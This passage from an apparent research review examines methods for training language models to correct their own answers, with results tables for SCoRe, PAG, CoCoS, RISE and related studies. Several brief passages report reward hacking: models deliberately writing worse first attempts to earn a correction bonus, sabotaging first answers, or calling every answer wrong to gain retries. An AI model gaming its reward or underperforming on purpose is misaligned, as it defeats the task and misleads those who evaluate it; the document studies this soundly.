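| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

Neither model got better at correcting wrong answers as the share of corrective traces rose, and accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points with no clear trend.

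This contrasts sharply with the BoolQ experiments by Yang and colleagues, in which the mixture of traces largely determined whether Llama2-7B changed its answers. One reason may be that Kang and colleagues varied the mixture less than the percentages suggest. A corrective trace needs only one correction, and its other reflections can all be confirmations. On the benchmarks, Qwen3-8B gave roughly four to seven candidates per problem. If its training traces had a similar number of candidates and one correction each, corrections would make up only about a sixth to a third of the reflections, even in the 100% set.

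The flat results also do not show whether v or h failed to rise, because the measure, in the terms of Zhao and colleagues, combines the decision to try again with the chance of finding a better answer. It also counts each step separately, so a model that restates a wrong answer five times before fixing it scores much lower than one that fixes it at once. Kang and colleagues do not report how often the fine-tuned models changed one wrong answer to another, which would help to separate the two factors.

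Distribution shift is another possible cause. Qwen3-8B wrote the errors in the traces and went on to solve every problem in them. The fine-tuned Llama model got about 73% of the test problems wrong, and many of those were probably beyond its ability. Learning how a stronger model recovers from a slip may not help much with such errors.

Supervised training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning also improved reflection very little. Kang and colleagues compared two open reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points from better first answers and 0.1 from reflection, and the 32-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 and 0.3.

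### From long reasoning to two attempts

Some of these findings probably carry over to two-attempt traces. In both settings, training on the text after an answer can improve the first answer, and adding corrections to the traces does not guarantee that the model will fix more errors. A higher final score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to correct itself.

Confirmation works differently in the two settings, however. In long reasoning, a model can confirm an answer by solving the problem another way, so the training text includes a second solution. In two-attempt traces, it can confirm an answer by copying it word for word. Adding confirmations may therefore improve first answers when the training data is long reasoning but encourage copying when it is two-attempt traces, as correct-to-correct traces may have done with Gemini.

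A reasoning model can also stop or continue once it has an answer, while the two-attempt instruction always requires a second attempt. Kang and colleagues don't mention masking the wrong candidates in the corrective traces, so their models probably trained on those too. Accuracy was about the same with and without the corrective traces, so any harm was small.

### More retries with the same success rate

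The fine-tuning experiment in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* separates the two factors. With more examples of recovery in its training data, Llama-3.1-8B started again more often after an artificial disturbance had pushed it off topic (v rose), but its retries succeeded no more often (h did not rise).

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the training examples. Each had two to four sentences on an unrelated subject, such as Roman aqueducts in an answer about adding fractions, then a sentence admitting the mistake, then a correct answer. They mixed these examples with ordinary answers in nine proportions, from 10% to 90% corrections, and fine-tuned a separate model on each mixture. They collected about 1,400 answers per model and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score every attempt from 0 to 100.

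Before fine-tuning, the model restarted at most 1.2% of its answers. The training examples used the same 38 everyday questions as the study's main tests, so a lack of good answers to learn from cannot explain why the retries did not improve.

One explanation is that whatever caused the error was still present during the retry. The researchers tested this on the larger Llama-3.3-70B, without fine-tuning. They gave the model the off-topic opening of an earlier answer and let it continue with the disturbance switched off. The model restarted its answer in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those retries were better. With the disturbance on, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of comparable cases, and about half of those retries were better.

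Ordinary mistakes, such as the wrong steps that models repeated in the error-injection experiments, may persist for a similar reason. But an artificial disturbance only crudely imitates such mistakes, and the researchers tried only one fine-tuning recipe on one small model. They also never trained it with the disturbance active, which they suggest might improve its retries.

### Corrections of factual claims

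Models can also revise often but rarely succeed without any training on corrections. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, write long factual answers, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to find false claims in them. They showed Gemma 1.14 million of these claims, told it that a grader had flagged each one as possibly false, and asked it to keep, correct or retract the claim. This is not intrinsic self-correction, because Gemma was told which claims might be false.

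Gemma tried to correct 47.7% of the false claims, kept 39.5% and retracted 12.8%. Only 14.7% of its attempted corrections fixed the error, and most of the others failed to address what was wrong. Gemma therefore repaired about 7% of the false claims. Even if it had tried to correct all of them with the same success rate, it would have fixed fewer than one in six.

Prasad and colleagues then trained Gemma with reinforcement learning. The rewards came mainly from probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate whether a correction or retraction is good. The table shows percentages averaged over three test runs. The last column covers true claims that the detection system flagged by mistake.

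| Training steps | False claims fixed | False claims retracted | True claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 12.9 | 37.1 |
| 60 | 2.6 | 50.3 | 5.4 |
| 360 | 16.5 | 35.7 | 0.0 |

In the first 60 steps, Gemma learned to withdraw claims far more often, but it fixed fewer of them. By step 360, it fixed about four times as many as at the start. Before training, Gemma already attempted to correct nearly half of the false claims it saw, so more frequent attempts can hardly explain the whole increase, and its corrections must also have improved.

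By the end, Gemma never kept a true claim once the system had flagged it. Gemma got no reward for keeping a claim, and 88% of the flags were right, so always changing flagged claims was a good strategy.

Training may have helped partly by making good corrections more likely, rather than by teaching Gemma new facts. When Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 responses per claim from the untrained model and used the probes to choose among them, the share of claims fixed rose from 4.2% to 14.0%. Gemma could already write many of the right corrections, but rarely did on a single try.

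### When the corrections are inconsistent

More corrections may also fail to help if they follow no rule the model can learn. Evidence comes from automatic post-editing, in which a model reads a sentence and its machine translation, then writes a better translation. The training examples have the same form as self-correction traces, except that another system writes the draft.

In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on professional translators' edits of English–Sinhala translations. They scored the results by translation edit rate (TER), roughly the number of word edits per 100 words needed to reach the human version, so lower is better. The table's last column gives the average change in TER on the sentences the model edited. Its figures do not exactly match those in the other columns because they were calculated with a different way of splitting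 text into words.

| Text | Training examples | TER of draft | TER after fine-tuned model | Sentences edited | Change per edited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 5,728 | 24.98 | 25.85 | 23.6% | +6.3 |
| News | 13,305 | 7.93 | 7.91 | 37.7% | −0.9 |
| Wikipedia | 17,471 | 14.89 | 14.88 | 41.6% | −1.1 |
| Low-quality drafts | 10,332 | 59.19 | 56.89 | 79.8% | −3.2 |

On literature, the model mostly copied the draft, and its edits usually made the translation worse. Wijesiri and colleagues examined 200 literary sentences that all needed an edit. The model copied 71.5% of the drafts unchanged and matched the human version in eight sentences (4.0%), seven of which needed only a change of punctuation.

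Copying the draft was the best this model could do on literature. Wijesiri and colleagues added a penalty during generation for words that did not appear at about the same place in the draft, and increased it until the model copied almost everything. The TER fell as the penalty rose, but never dropped meaningfully below that of the draft. On the low-quality drafts, some of the model's edits were worth keeping, and a moderate penalty reduced the TER to 55.21, which was better than both the draft and the model's edits without a penalty.

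The literature model's probabilities also gave no usable sign of where to edit, averaging 0.95 both for the words it was right to copy and for the words it should have changed. Less copying alone would not have helped. NLLB-600M, a translation model from Meta, copied only 48.0% of the 200 sentences, but it matched the human version in just 2.5%, and its TER on the full test set was 5.80 points worse than the draft's.

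Wijesiri and colleagues suspect that the translators' edits were inconsistent. The translators were free to improve style as well as fix errors, so they might change a phrase in one sentence and leave it alone in another. About half of the literary edits were stylistic changes or complete rewrites. That share was almost the same for Wikipedia, where the model's edits helped on average, so style edits alone cannot explain the failure. Removing the style edits and rewrites from the literature data and retraining did not help.

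The researchers present inconsistency as a hypothesis, and the amount of training data is another possible explanation. Fine-tuning clearly made Sinhala translations worse on only two sets, literature and a set of maths and health texts, which also had the fewest training examples. But the English–Tamil results do not follow that pattern. Performance fell by 0.28 points on the largest Tamil set (23,880 examples) and rose by 0.11 on the smallest (8,794).

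Another Tamil experiment by Wijesiri and colleagues closely resembles Pair-SFT. They paired a weaker system's drafts of news articles with translators' edits of Google's drafts of the same articles, so the corrections were not written for the drafts they were paired with. Fine-tuning on these pairs made the TER 3.36 points worse than leaving the drafts alone, and 0.18 points worse even with the best penalty. For the low-quality Sinhala drafts, which translators had edited directly, fine-tuning improved the TER by 2.30 points. The two experiments also differ in language and subject matter, so the pairing may not be the only cause of the gap.

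## Training on the model's own current mistakes

The direct way to fix distribution shift is to sample the first attempts from the current model. If a model trained that way still stops editing, out-of-date first attempts can't be the reason. Reinforcement learning does this by default, since the model samples answers throughout training. A checker scores them, and training makes the answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

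### Collapse on fresh data

Kumar and colleagues first tried plain multi-turn reinforcement learning. Gemini wrote both attempts, and only the revision earned a reward, 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both attempts improved together, so the self-correction gain did not grow as they had expected. The model also soon stopped changing its answer on the second attempt. They conclude that on-policy data can fix distribution shift but not behaviour collapse, which they attribute to two strategies scoring equally well on the training problems.

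Copying may also be the best policy for a model that is poor at finding its own errors. Suppose the signs of error that the model can detect put the probability that its first answer is wrong at P. Suppose also that changing a wrong answer gives the right one with probability h, and that changing a right answer always spoils it. Keeping the answer then earns 1 − P on average, and changing it earns Ph. Changing pays only if

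$$P>\frac{1}{1+h}.$$

With h = 0.2, the model has to be more than 83% sure that it made a mistake. This calculation, which is not from Kumar and colleagues' paper, implies that reinforcement learning will mostly teach such a model to leave its answers alone, even on perfectly fresh data. Fixes should become more common only if the model gets better at detecting errors or at finding the right answer.

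### The two stages of SCoRe

SCoRe is Kumar and colleagues' attempt to prevent the collapse. Stage I loosens the tie between the two attempts, and Stage II then trains both. Write r(y) for the reward of an answer and π_ref for the original model. Stage I maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(y_2)-\beta_2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where the model samples the first attempt y₁ and then the revision y₂. The KL penalty covers the first attempt only, with a weight β₂ of 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code. (A much weaker penalty, with weight β₁ = 0.01, applies to both attempts throughout.) Because the first attempts have to stay close to the original model's, Gemini can't earn more by answering better at once and copying. It has to write better revisions.

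However, this objective doesn't require the revision to use the first attempt. A model would get just as much reward by ignoring its first answer and solving the problem more carefully the second time.

Stage II starts from the resulting model and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(y_1)+r(y_2)+\alpha\big(r(y_2)-r(y_1)\big)-\beta_1\sum_{i=1}^{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{(i)}\Big],$$

where D_KL⁽ⁱ⁾ is the divergence from the original model at attempt i. The term with α is a bonus for progress, which Kumar and colleagues add to the reward of the revision. With α = 10, the four possible outcomes earn the following:

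| First attempt | Revision | Reward for first attempt | Bonus | Reward for revision, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | +10 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Kumar and colleagues intended the bonus to make correcting an answer more attractive than answering well and copying. The table suggests a slightly different effect. After a wrong first attempt, a right revision earns 11 points more than a wrong one, and after a right first attempt the difference is also 11. The algebra shows why:

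$$r(y_2)+\alpha\big(r(y_2)-r(y_1)\big)=(1+\alpha)\,r(y_2)-\alpha\,r(y_1).$$

The last term depends only on the first attempt, which the model has already written when it starts to revise. So on average the bonus does not change which revision is best, and changing an answer still raises the expected reward only when P exceeds 1/(1+h). The bonus does make the revision count 11 times as much relative to the first attempt and the KL penalty.

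SCoRe credits each attempt only with its own reward. If the first attempt also received a share of the later bonus, the model could earn more by getting that attempt wrong. Reinforcement learning often passes later rewards back to earlier actions, multiplied by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.8 and α = 10, a wrong first attempt that the model later fixed would earn 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, while a right one that it kept would earn only 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. With α = 1, the wrong attempt would earn 1.6, less than the 1.8 for the right one. Kumar and colleagues used γ = 0.8 and α = 1 in a multi-turn run, and the model collapsed into not correcting, just as in plain multi-turn training.

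In some experiments they also mixed in first attempts sampled from the original Gemini, and they report that this can help substantially when training data is limited. So old first attempts are not harmful in themselves, at least when the model also trains on its current ones.

### Fewer spoiled answers, and some new fixes

The table compares SCoRe with the same models before training. The counts in brackets are again the published percentages converted to problems.

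| Test and model | Right at first attempt | Right at revision | Gain (points) | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before | 52.6% (263) | 41.4% (207) | −11.2 | 4.6% (23) | 15.8% (79) |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% (300) | 64.4% (322) | +4.4 | 5.8% (29) | 1.4% (7) |
| HumanEval, before | 53.7% (88) | 56.7% (93) | +3.0 | 7.9% (13) | 4.9% (8) |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% (86) | 64.6% (106) | +12.2 | 15.2% (25) | 3.0% (5) |

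Both of SCoRe's gains are clearly different from zero (p ≈ 0.0003 for each by the sign test), unlike the gain from Pair-SFT.

On MATH, the gain from self-correction was 15.6 points higher after SCoRe training than before. Spoiling fewer correct answers accounts for 14.4 of those points, and fixing more wrong ones accounts for only 1.2, or six problems. The share of wrong answers fixed rose from 9.7% to 14.5%, partly because there were fewer to fix, but a difference of that size could be chance (p ≈ 0.12).

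A model can also learn to spoil fewer answers when revising without being trained to revise. Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemini on single answers only, and its accuracy on MATH then fell by 2.4 points on revision, compared with 11.2 points before training. The Self-Refine prompt limited the drop to 1.0 point with no training at all. With SCoRe, accuracy rose by 4.4 points on revision, which is 5.4 points better than the Self-Refine result.

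The results on HumanEval are better evidence that SCoRe teaches correction. The gain from revising rose by 9.2 points, of which 7.3 came from more fixes, and the repair rate rose from 17% to 32% (p ≈ 0.03). But the first attempts did not improve, and training on single answers with ordinary reinforcement learning might have put some of the same skill into them. Kumar and colleagues don't report that comparison for code. They do for MATH, where the model trained on single answers got 61.8% right on its first attempt and SCoRe got 64.4% right after revising.

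Revising also improved accuracy more than drawing extra samples did. With 32 solutions per problem and a majority vote, drawing all 32 independently raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while drawing 16 and revising each one raised it by 10.5 points.

### Removing one part at a time

Kumar and colleagues also trained versions of SCoRe with one component missing or replaced, and tested them on MATH.

| Version | First attempt | Revision | Gain (points) |
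|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR instead of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Skipping Stage I halved the gain, although the data still came from the current model. This fits the view that the collapse depends on the model that training starts from. Training can only reinforce corrections that the model samples, and a model whose two attempts are nearly always alike samples few. Removing the bonus made revisions 1.8 points worse and did not change the score on first attempts, as one would expect if the bonus mainly adds weight to the revision.

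Replacing reinforcement learning with STaR lowered both accuracies by several points. STaR's traces are never very old, but unlike reinforcement learning, it has no bonus and discards failed revisions, so training never directly makes a spoiled answer less likely. Kumar and colleagues take the result as evidence that on-policy samples are especially important for self-correction, but these other differences could also have caused it. Even so, this run's gain of 2.2 points is more than either STaR run achieved from the original Gemini (−14.2 and +0.4), which again suggests that the starting point matters.

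These differences are small. The full method's gain is 22 problems and the other three versions' gains are 11 to 13, each from a single run. If every version switched about as many answers as full SCoRe did (36), the difference between two gains would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. The ablations are consistent with each part helping, but no single comparison establishes that a part helps.

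### Replications on open models

*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reimplemented SCoRe, because the official code is not public, and compared it with simpler training on three open models. The first two columns show accuracy on MATH500, and the last shows an average over four mathematics tests. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of the first attempt and of the final answer, averaged over 32 samples per problem.

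| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 → 52.4 | 28.7 → 26.6 | 32.7 → 32.8 |
| Single answers only | 61.6 → 62.4 | 32.4 → 32.4 | 34.7 → 35.5 |
| Plain multi-turn | 62.1 → 64.0 | 33.3 → 35.4 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| SCoRe | 61.9 → 63.9 | 32.0 → 35.2 | 34.8 → 37.4 |
| PAG | 62.2 → 65.2 | 35.1 → 36.7 | 36.3 → 38.3 |

The collapse appeared again on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Under plain multi-turn training, the share of answers the model changed when revising fell quickly, and SCoRe only partly prevented this drop. But the two methods ended with almost the same accuracy, and plain training still produced a 1.9-point gain from revising, so a model that seldom changes its answer can make useful changes.

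SCoRe also helps open models. Its final answers scored 2.3 to 2.8 points higher than the first answers of a model trained only on single answers, close to the 2.6-point gain for Gemini on MATH. However, plain multi-turn training produced nearly the same gain, 2.2 to 3.0 points, so most of the benefit may not depend on SCoRe's two stages.

In Jiang and colleagues' own method, PAG (Policy as Generative Verifier), the model first writes a judgement of its answer and revises only if it has found an error. Training rewards right answers and right judgements separately. This removes the need for Stage I. When Jiang and colleagues made the model revise regardless of its judgement, the share of changed answers again fell rapidly.

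Training taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to judge its answers fairly well, but it still couldn't correct most of the errors it found. It recognised 65.8% of its wrong answers and accepted 91.2% of its right ones. Since 62.2% of its first answers were right, it correctly flagged errors on about 25% of all problems and wrongly flagged right answers on about 5%. Yet accuracy rose by only 3.0 points. Even if revision spoiled every right answer the model had flagged, it fixed at most about 8.5% of all problems, or a third of the errors it had found.

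PAG also doesn't credit the model's judgement of its answer with later rewards. When Jiang and colleagues included those rewards, the model learned to call every answer wrong, because this always gave it another attempt.

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) tested whether SCoRe helps a model judge objections to its answer. They used it to train Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B three times each, then had 17 challengers, most of them other models, argue against the answers the models had given before training. The table shows how often a model kept a right answer against a wrong challenger, and how often it ended on the right answer when its first answer was wrong and the challenger was right.

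| Model | Held when right | Yielded when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 53.4% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 49.6% | 88.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B, before training | 24.8% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 31.9% | 93.1% |

SCoRe raised first-answer accuracy, averaged over nine benchmarks, by 2.0 points for Qwen and 5.9 for Gemma. It barely changed Qwen's ability to distinguish good objections from bad ones, while Gemma kept slightly more right answers. SCoRe doesn't train models to judge objections, since its training conversations contain no opposing argument. The runs were also short, with 250 steps for Qwen and 100 for Gemma, compared with 3,000 for Gemini on MATH.

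However, the skill can be trained. Abbasloo and Cheng's own method has the model argue against its answer, judge the argument and then answer again, and it rewards both the judgment and the answers. After this training, Qwen kept 89.4% of its correct answers but yielded in only 58.3% of the cases where it should have.

### Small models on which Stage I broke down

SCoRe needs a model that already revises to some extent. When Cho and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-1.5B on programming tasks, training failed in Stage I. The model's first attempts drifted further and further from the original model's, despite the penalty meant to keep them close, and the reward fell to zero.

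They suspected the two attempts were too alike, since Qwen, unlike Gemini, mostly copied its first attempt even before training. If a model writes the same program twice, almost any change to its parameters that improves the second copy also alters the first. The reward then pushes the model to change its program, while the penalty pushes it to keep the program the same.

To test this, Cho and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to give two different answers by deliberately overfitting it to traces that paired Qwen's first attempts with Gemini's revisions. Stage I no longer broke down with this model, even with the penalty weight of 0.25 that Kumar and colleagues used for code. Removing the penalty also stopped the breakdown in the ordinary Qwen model.

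Both results support the explanation, but the first has a confound. The special traces came from MBPP, the same collection of Python tasks that Cho and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuned model had probably already learned many of the solutions. It would then have been rewarded more often, which could have kept its training stable even if its two answers had been alike.

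Llama-3.2-1B made no edit in 99% of cases. Overlap with the penalty can't explain this either, because the model's training collapsed with the penalty and eventually without it. Cho and colleagues blame the all-or-nothing reward, since a model that almost never passes all the tests gets almost no information about which changes help. STaR on revisions has the same weakness when a model produces no successful corrections to start from. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a similar failure in models with too little reasoning ability in Korean. Reinforcement learning didn't teach them to correct wrong solutions or improve their reasoning.

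Cho and colleagues' remedy, CoCoS, replaces Stage I and its penalty with a different reward. Each answer scores the share of unit tests that it passes, so a revision can earn something for partial progress. The reward for the whole conversation is

$$R=(r_2-r_1)+\gamma r_1=r_2-(1-\gamma)\,r_1,$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two attempts. Here γ sets how much the first attempt counts, and both attempts share the reward. Cho and colleagues chose γ = 0.5. With γ = 0, the model deliberately wrote worse first attempts so that it could improve on them. With γ = 1, only the revision counts, and the model failed to learn self-correction, as in plain multi-turn training.

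Setting γ to 0.5 is a reasonable compromise, judging by the trained model's results. Qwen kept 96% of its right first attempts and fixed 20% of its wrong ones. If we treat every program as simply right or wrong, the average reward was 0.96 − 0.5 = 0.46 after a right first attempt and 0.20 after a wrong one, so the model did better by being right the first time. With γ = 0, the average after a right first attempt would have been −0.04, lower than after a wrong one. Abbasloo and Cheng report seeing models sabotage their first answers during development, though not in their final runs.

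The table shows results on the 500 MBPP test problems. In the comparison method, Turn-RL, the model trains with the same reward but revises a fixed set of first attempts sampled beforehand.

| Model and method | First attempt | Revision | Fixed | Spoiled | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Turn-RL | 46.4% | 48.6% | 4.0% | 1.8% | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, CoCoS | 45.0% | 54.2% | 11.0% | 1.8% | +9.2 |
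| Llama-3.2-1B, Turn-RL | 16.6% | 16.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoCoS | 57.2% | 59.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, Turn-RL | 36.4% | 55.4% | 19.8% | 0.8% | +19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, CoCoS | 48.2% | 60.4% | 13.0% | 0.8% | +12.2 |

This comparison comes close to a direct test of distribution shift, because the two methods differ mainly in whether the first attempts are current. For Qwen, training on current attempts almost tripled the repair rate. DeepSeek, however, learned to correct its own attempts well from a fixed set, with a repair rate of 31%, compared with 25% for CoCoS. A model can therefore learn to correct new attempts by training on old ones.

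CoCoS still gave DeepSeek the higher final accuracy, because it started from better first attempts. CoCoS gained between 1.8 and 5.9 points on HumanEval and ODEX, two tests that the models had not trained on.

Some of these corrections are trivial. The prompt includes the unit tests, and in one example from Cho and colleagues, the first program's only error is that its function name doesn't match the one in the tests. The revision changes only that name. They don't report how many of the fixes are of this kind.

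The partial scores helped, but they were not essential. With a reward only for passing every test, Qwen's gain was still 6.2 points.

### When the model can see that it failed

A model that knows its first attempt was wrong has no reason to copy it. But even then, the reward can steer training towards first attempts. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Correct*, trained models that see whether each attempt passed and stop once one does. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p₁ and the second, after a failure, with probability p₂, the chance of success within two attempts is

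$$p_1+(1-p_1)\,p_2.$$

If p₁ is the success rate of first attempts and p₂ is the success rate of second attempts after a failed first, raising p₁ by one point raises the success rate within two attempts by only 1 − p₂ points, because second attempts would have solved some of those problems anyway. Rewarding each attempt simply for being right ignores this and puts too much weight on the first. Ildiz and colleagues multiply each attempt's reward by the estimated chance that all later attempts would fail. On MATH, this gave the highest success rate within two attempts, mainly by improving second attempts, whereas the simple reward mostly improved first attempts. Both methods trained on fresh data, so the difference came from how they divided the credit between attempts.

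*MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed which revisions training compares. Its model writes code to reproduce a chart, receives the resulting chart or error message, and revises the code. After fine-tuning on 160,000 single-attempt examples, the model repeated its first attempt in more than 80% of cases. Further fine-tuning on 7,000 successful corrections by a larger model taught it to write a proper second attempt, but not to reliably improve on the first.

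In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the current model writes one first attempt and eight revisions of it, and training compares only those eight. Exact copies all earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor a copy just because it followed a good first attempt. A second stage trains both attempts together. The finished model improved charts even when its first code had already run. Larger general-purpose models made such charts slightly worse, and improved overall only because more of their code ran after revision.

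*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) combined fresh first attempts with supervised training. In each round, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B with ordinary reinforcement learning on programs it had just written for MBPP tasks, then used SFT on its failures. Each SFT input was a failing program with its error message, and the target was a correct program for the same task. The first attempts were always recent, so distribution shift should have been small.

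The model did not get better at repair. It fixed 4 of 34 failing programs before training, 2 of 33 after the first round and 3 of 36 after the sixth. These counts are too small to show a decline. In a shorter trial with five times the weight on the supervised loss, the model ended at 13.9%, slightly above its starting rate.

Other measurements show more clearly that the supervised step changed the model. After five rounds, its KL divergence from the original was about 34 times that of a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. The average length of the programs it trained on fell from 185 tokens to 86 over six rounds. Its score on HumanEval fell from 79.6% to 77.4%, but that drop came from a single run and may be chance.

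The design removes out-of-date first attempts but keeps another weakness of Pair-SFT. The target was a different program that had passed the tests, or the benchmark's own solution if no program had passed, so the model could again fit the traces without using the first attempt. Batjargal and Tomuro acknowledge that the choice of targets may have contributed to the failure and suggest training on verified repairs instead.

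## Where supervised training on corrections does work

Batjargal and Tomuro's supervised step did not improve repair, even though it used recent errors. But in four other projects, models improved after supervised training on corrections. Each project changed some part of the recipe that failed on Gemini, so they help show which conditions matter. They don't all measure the same thing, though, and revision accounts for little of some of the largest gains.

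### Errors and corrections in pretraining

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on synthetic school mathematics. A program writes each problem as a set of linked quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, and some can be computed only after others. All numbers stay between 0 and 22, which keeps the arithmetic easy. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on.

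The program can also insert this mistake. At the start of each solution step, with a fixed probability, it names a quantity that can't be computed yet, adds a special token that means "go back", and continues with a correct step. Ye and colleagues call these solutions retry data. They compared training on retry data with training on the same number of tokens of error-free solutions, so the models trained on retry data saw fewer problems.

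Retry data worked better than error-free data, especially on problems longer than any in training. On one of the hardest test sets, accuracy rose from 78.3% with error-free data to 94.5% when the program planted errors with probability 0.5. Masking the errors made almost no difference to average accuracy. The models also did not learn to make mistakes. When errors were planted with probability 0.2, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, because a correct step was still the most likely continuation.

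Ye and colleagues then tried to add the same skill to models they had already pretrained on error-free solutions. One method was LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small adjustment to some of them. A number called the rank sets the adjustment's capacity. The table shows average percentage accuracy across all test sets, with errors planted at a probability of 0.2.

| Training | Errors unmasked | Errors masked |
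|---|---|---|
| Error-free pretraining only | 91.8 | – |
| Then LoRA on retry data, rank 4 | 85.2 | 90.5 |
| Then LoRA on retry data, rank 128 | 92.1 | 92.9 |
| Then full fine-tuning on retry data | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Retry data from the start | 96.2 | 96.3 |

LoRA at the lowest rank made the model worse, and no rank improved it by more than 1.1 points. Full fine-tuning worked, but it took as many tokens as the original pretraining. That is about 39 billion tokens for the easier problems and 52 billion for the harder ones, calculated from the published settings. Pretraining on retry data alone for the same total number of tokens did about equally well.

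Ye and colleagues conclude that correction requires large changes to a model's weights and belongs in pretraining. Their LoRA result may have a narrower explanation. They adapted only the embeddings and two of the matrices in each attention layer, so the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in each GPT-2 block, stayed frozen at every rank. Applying LoRA to all layers might have worked better.

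Detecting errors was much easier to add. A probe with few trainable parameters, attached to a model trained only on error-free data, predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity could be computed next. But when the researchers used such a probe to reject bad steps and sample new ones, accuracy on a hard test set rose only from 78% to 80%. Pretraining on retry data raised it to about 95%. The researchers take this as evidence that correction is a separate and harder skill than detection.

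But the 99% covers all quantities in a problem. When the model had just made a mistake, the probe recognised it only about 60% of the time. Sampling new steps helped considerably more when a perfect detector replaced the probe. So undetected errors explain part of the poor result, and detection is easy only on average. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap between planted errors and those made by a sister model.

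It is also unclear how much of the improvement from retry data comes from learning to correct errors. Each planted error is a labelled example of a quantity that can't be computed yet, which could help a model choose the right step the first time. In another experiment, the program planted a random later step of the solution as the "error", though some of these steps could already have been computed. Average accuracy still reached 95.5% at the best setting, so retry data can help even when some of its errors aren't real. Accuracy fell to 74.6% when the planting probability was one half.

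This study differed from the Gemini experiments in the scale of training and in using errors that could be recognised from the text of the problem. Distribution shift remained, because a program wrote all the errors.

### Repeated rounds on the model's own attempts

RISE, a method from Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, is closer to the two-attempt setting. In each round, the current model attempts every training problem several times in a row, and a fixed prompt after each attempt tells it to correct itself. The researchers then obtain a better answer to follow each attempt, either from a stronger model or by taking the best of 16 samples from the model itself. They fine-tune on these answers with a weighted version of the SFT objective,

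$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t\mid s_t)\,\exp(r_t/\tau)\Big],$$

where s_t is the problem with all earlier attempts, ỹ_t the better answer, r_t its reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and τ a constant. With τ = 1, a right answer counts about 2.7 times as much as a wrong one. In practice they also adjusted the weights by the average reward on each problem, so that easy problems would not dominate.

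The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K. The score after five attempts comes from a majority vote over all five answers, so a fair baseline is a majority vote over five fresh answers to the same problem.

| Model | Source of better answers | First attempt | Five successive attempts | Five fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Before training | 10.5 | 11.1 | 22.8 |
| Llama2-7B | Stronger model, two rounds | 37.3 | 55.0 | 51.0 |
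| Mistral-7B | Before training | 33.7 | 39.0 | 49.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Stronger model, one round | 35.3 | 59.2 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Own samples, one round | 36.8 | 39.5 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Before training | 45.3 | 52.5 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Own samples, one round | 65.6 | 73.8 | 80.7 |

When trained with a stronger teacher, Llama2 improved on its first attempt by 17.7 points over four revisions, and Mistral improved by 23.9. Voting accounts for much of this, but the models also beat voting over fresh answers by 4.0 and 8.6 points, respectively. Solving the problem again each time would not produce that advantage, so this is good evidence that supervised training can teach a model to use its earlier attempts.

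The results with self-generated data are much weaker. After training, Llama-3 gained 8.2 points from revising (2.1 per revision), compared with 7.2 before training. Mistral gained 2.7 points (0.7 per revision), down from 5.3 before training. (Qu and colleagues give Mistral's gain as 6.6, which doesn't match the accuracies they report.) Both models did worse with successive attempts than with fresh answers. The training mainly improved first-attempt accuracy, which rose by 20.3 points for Llama-3.

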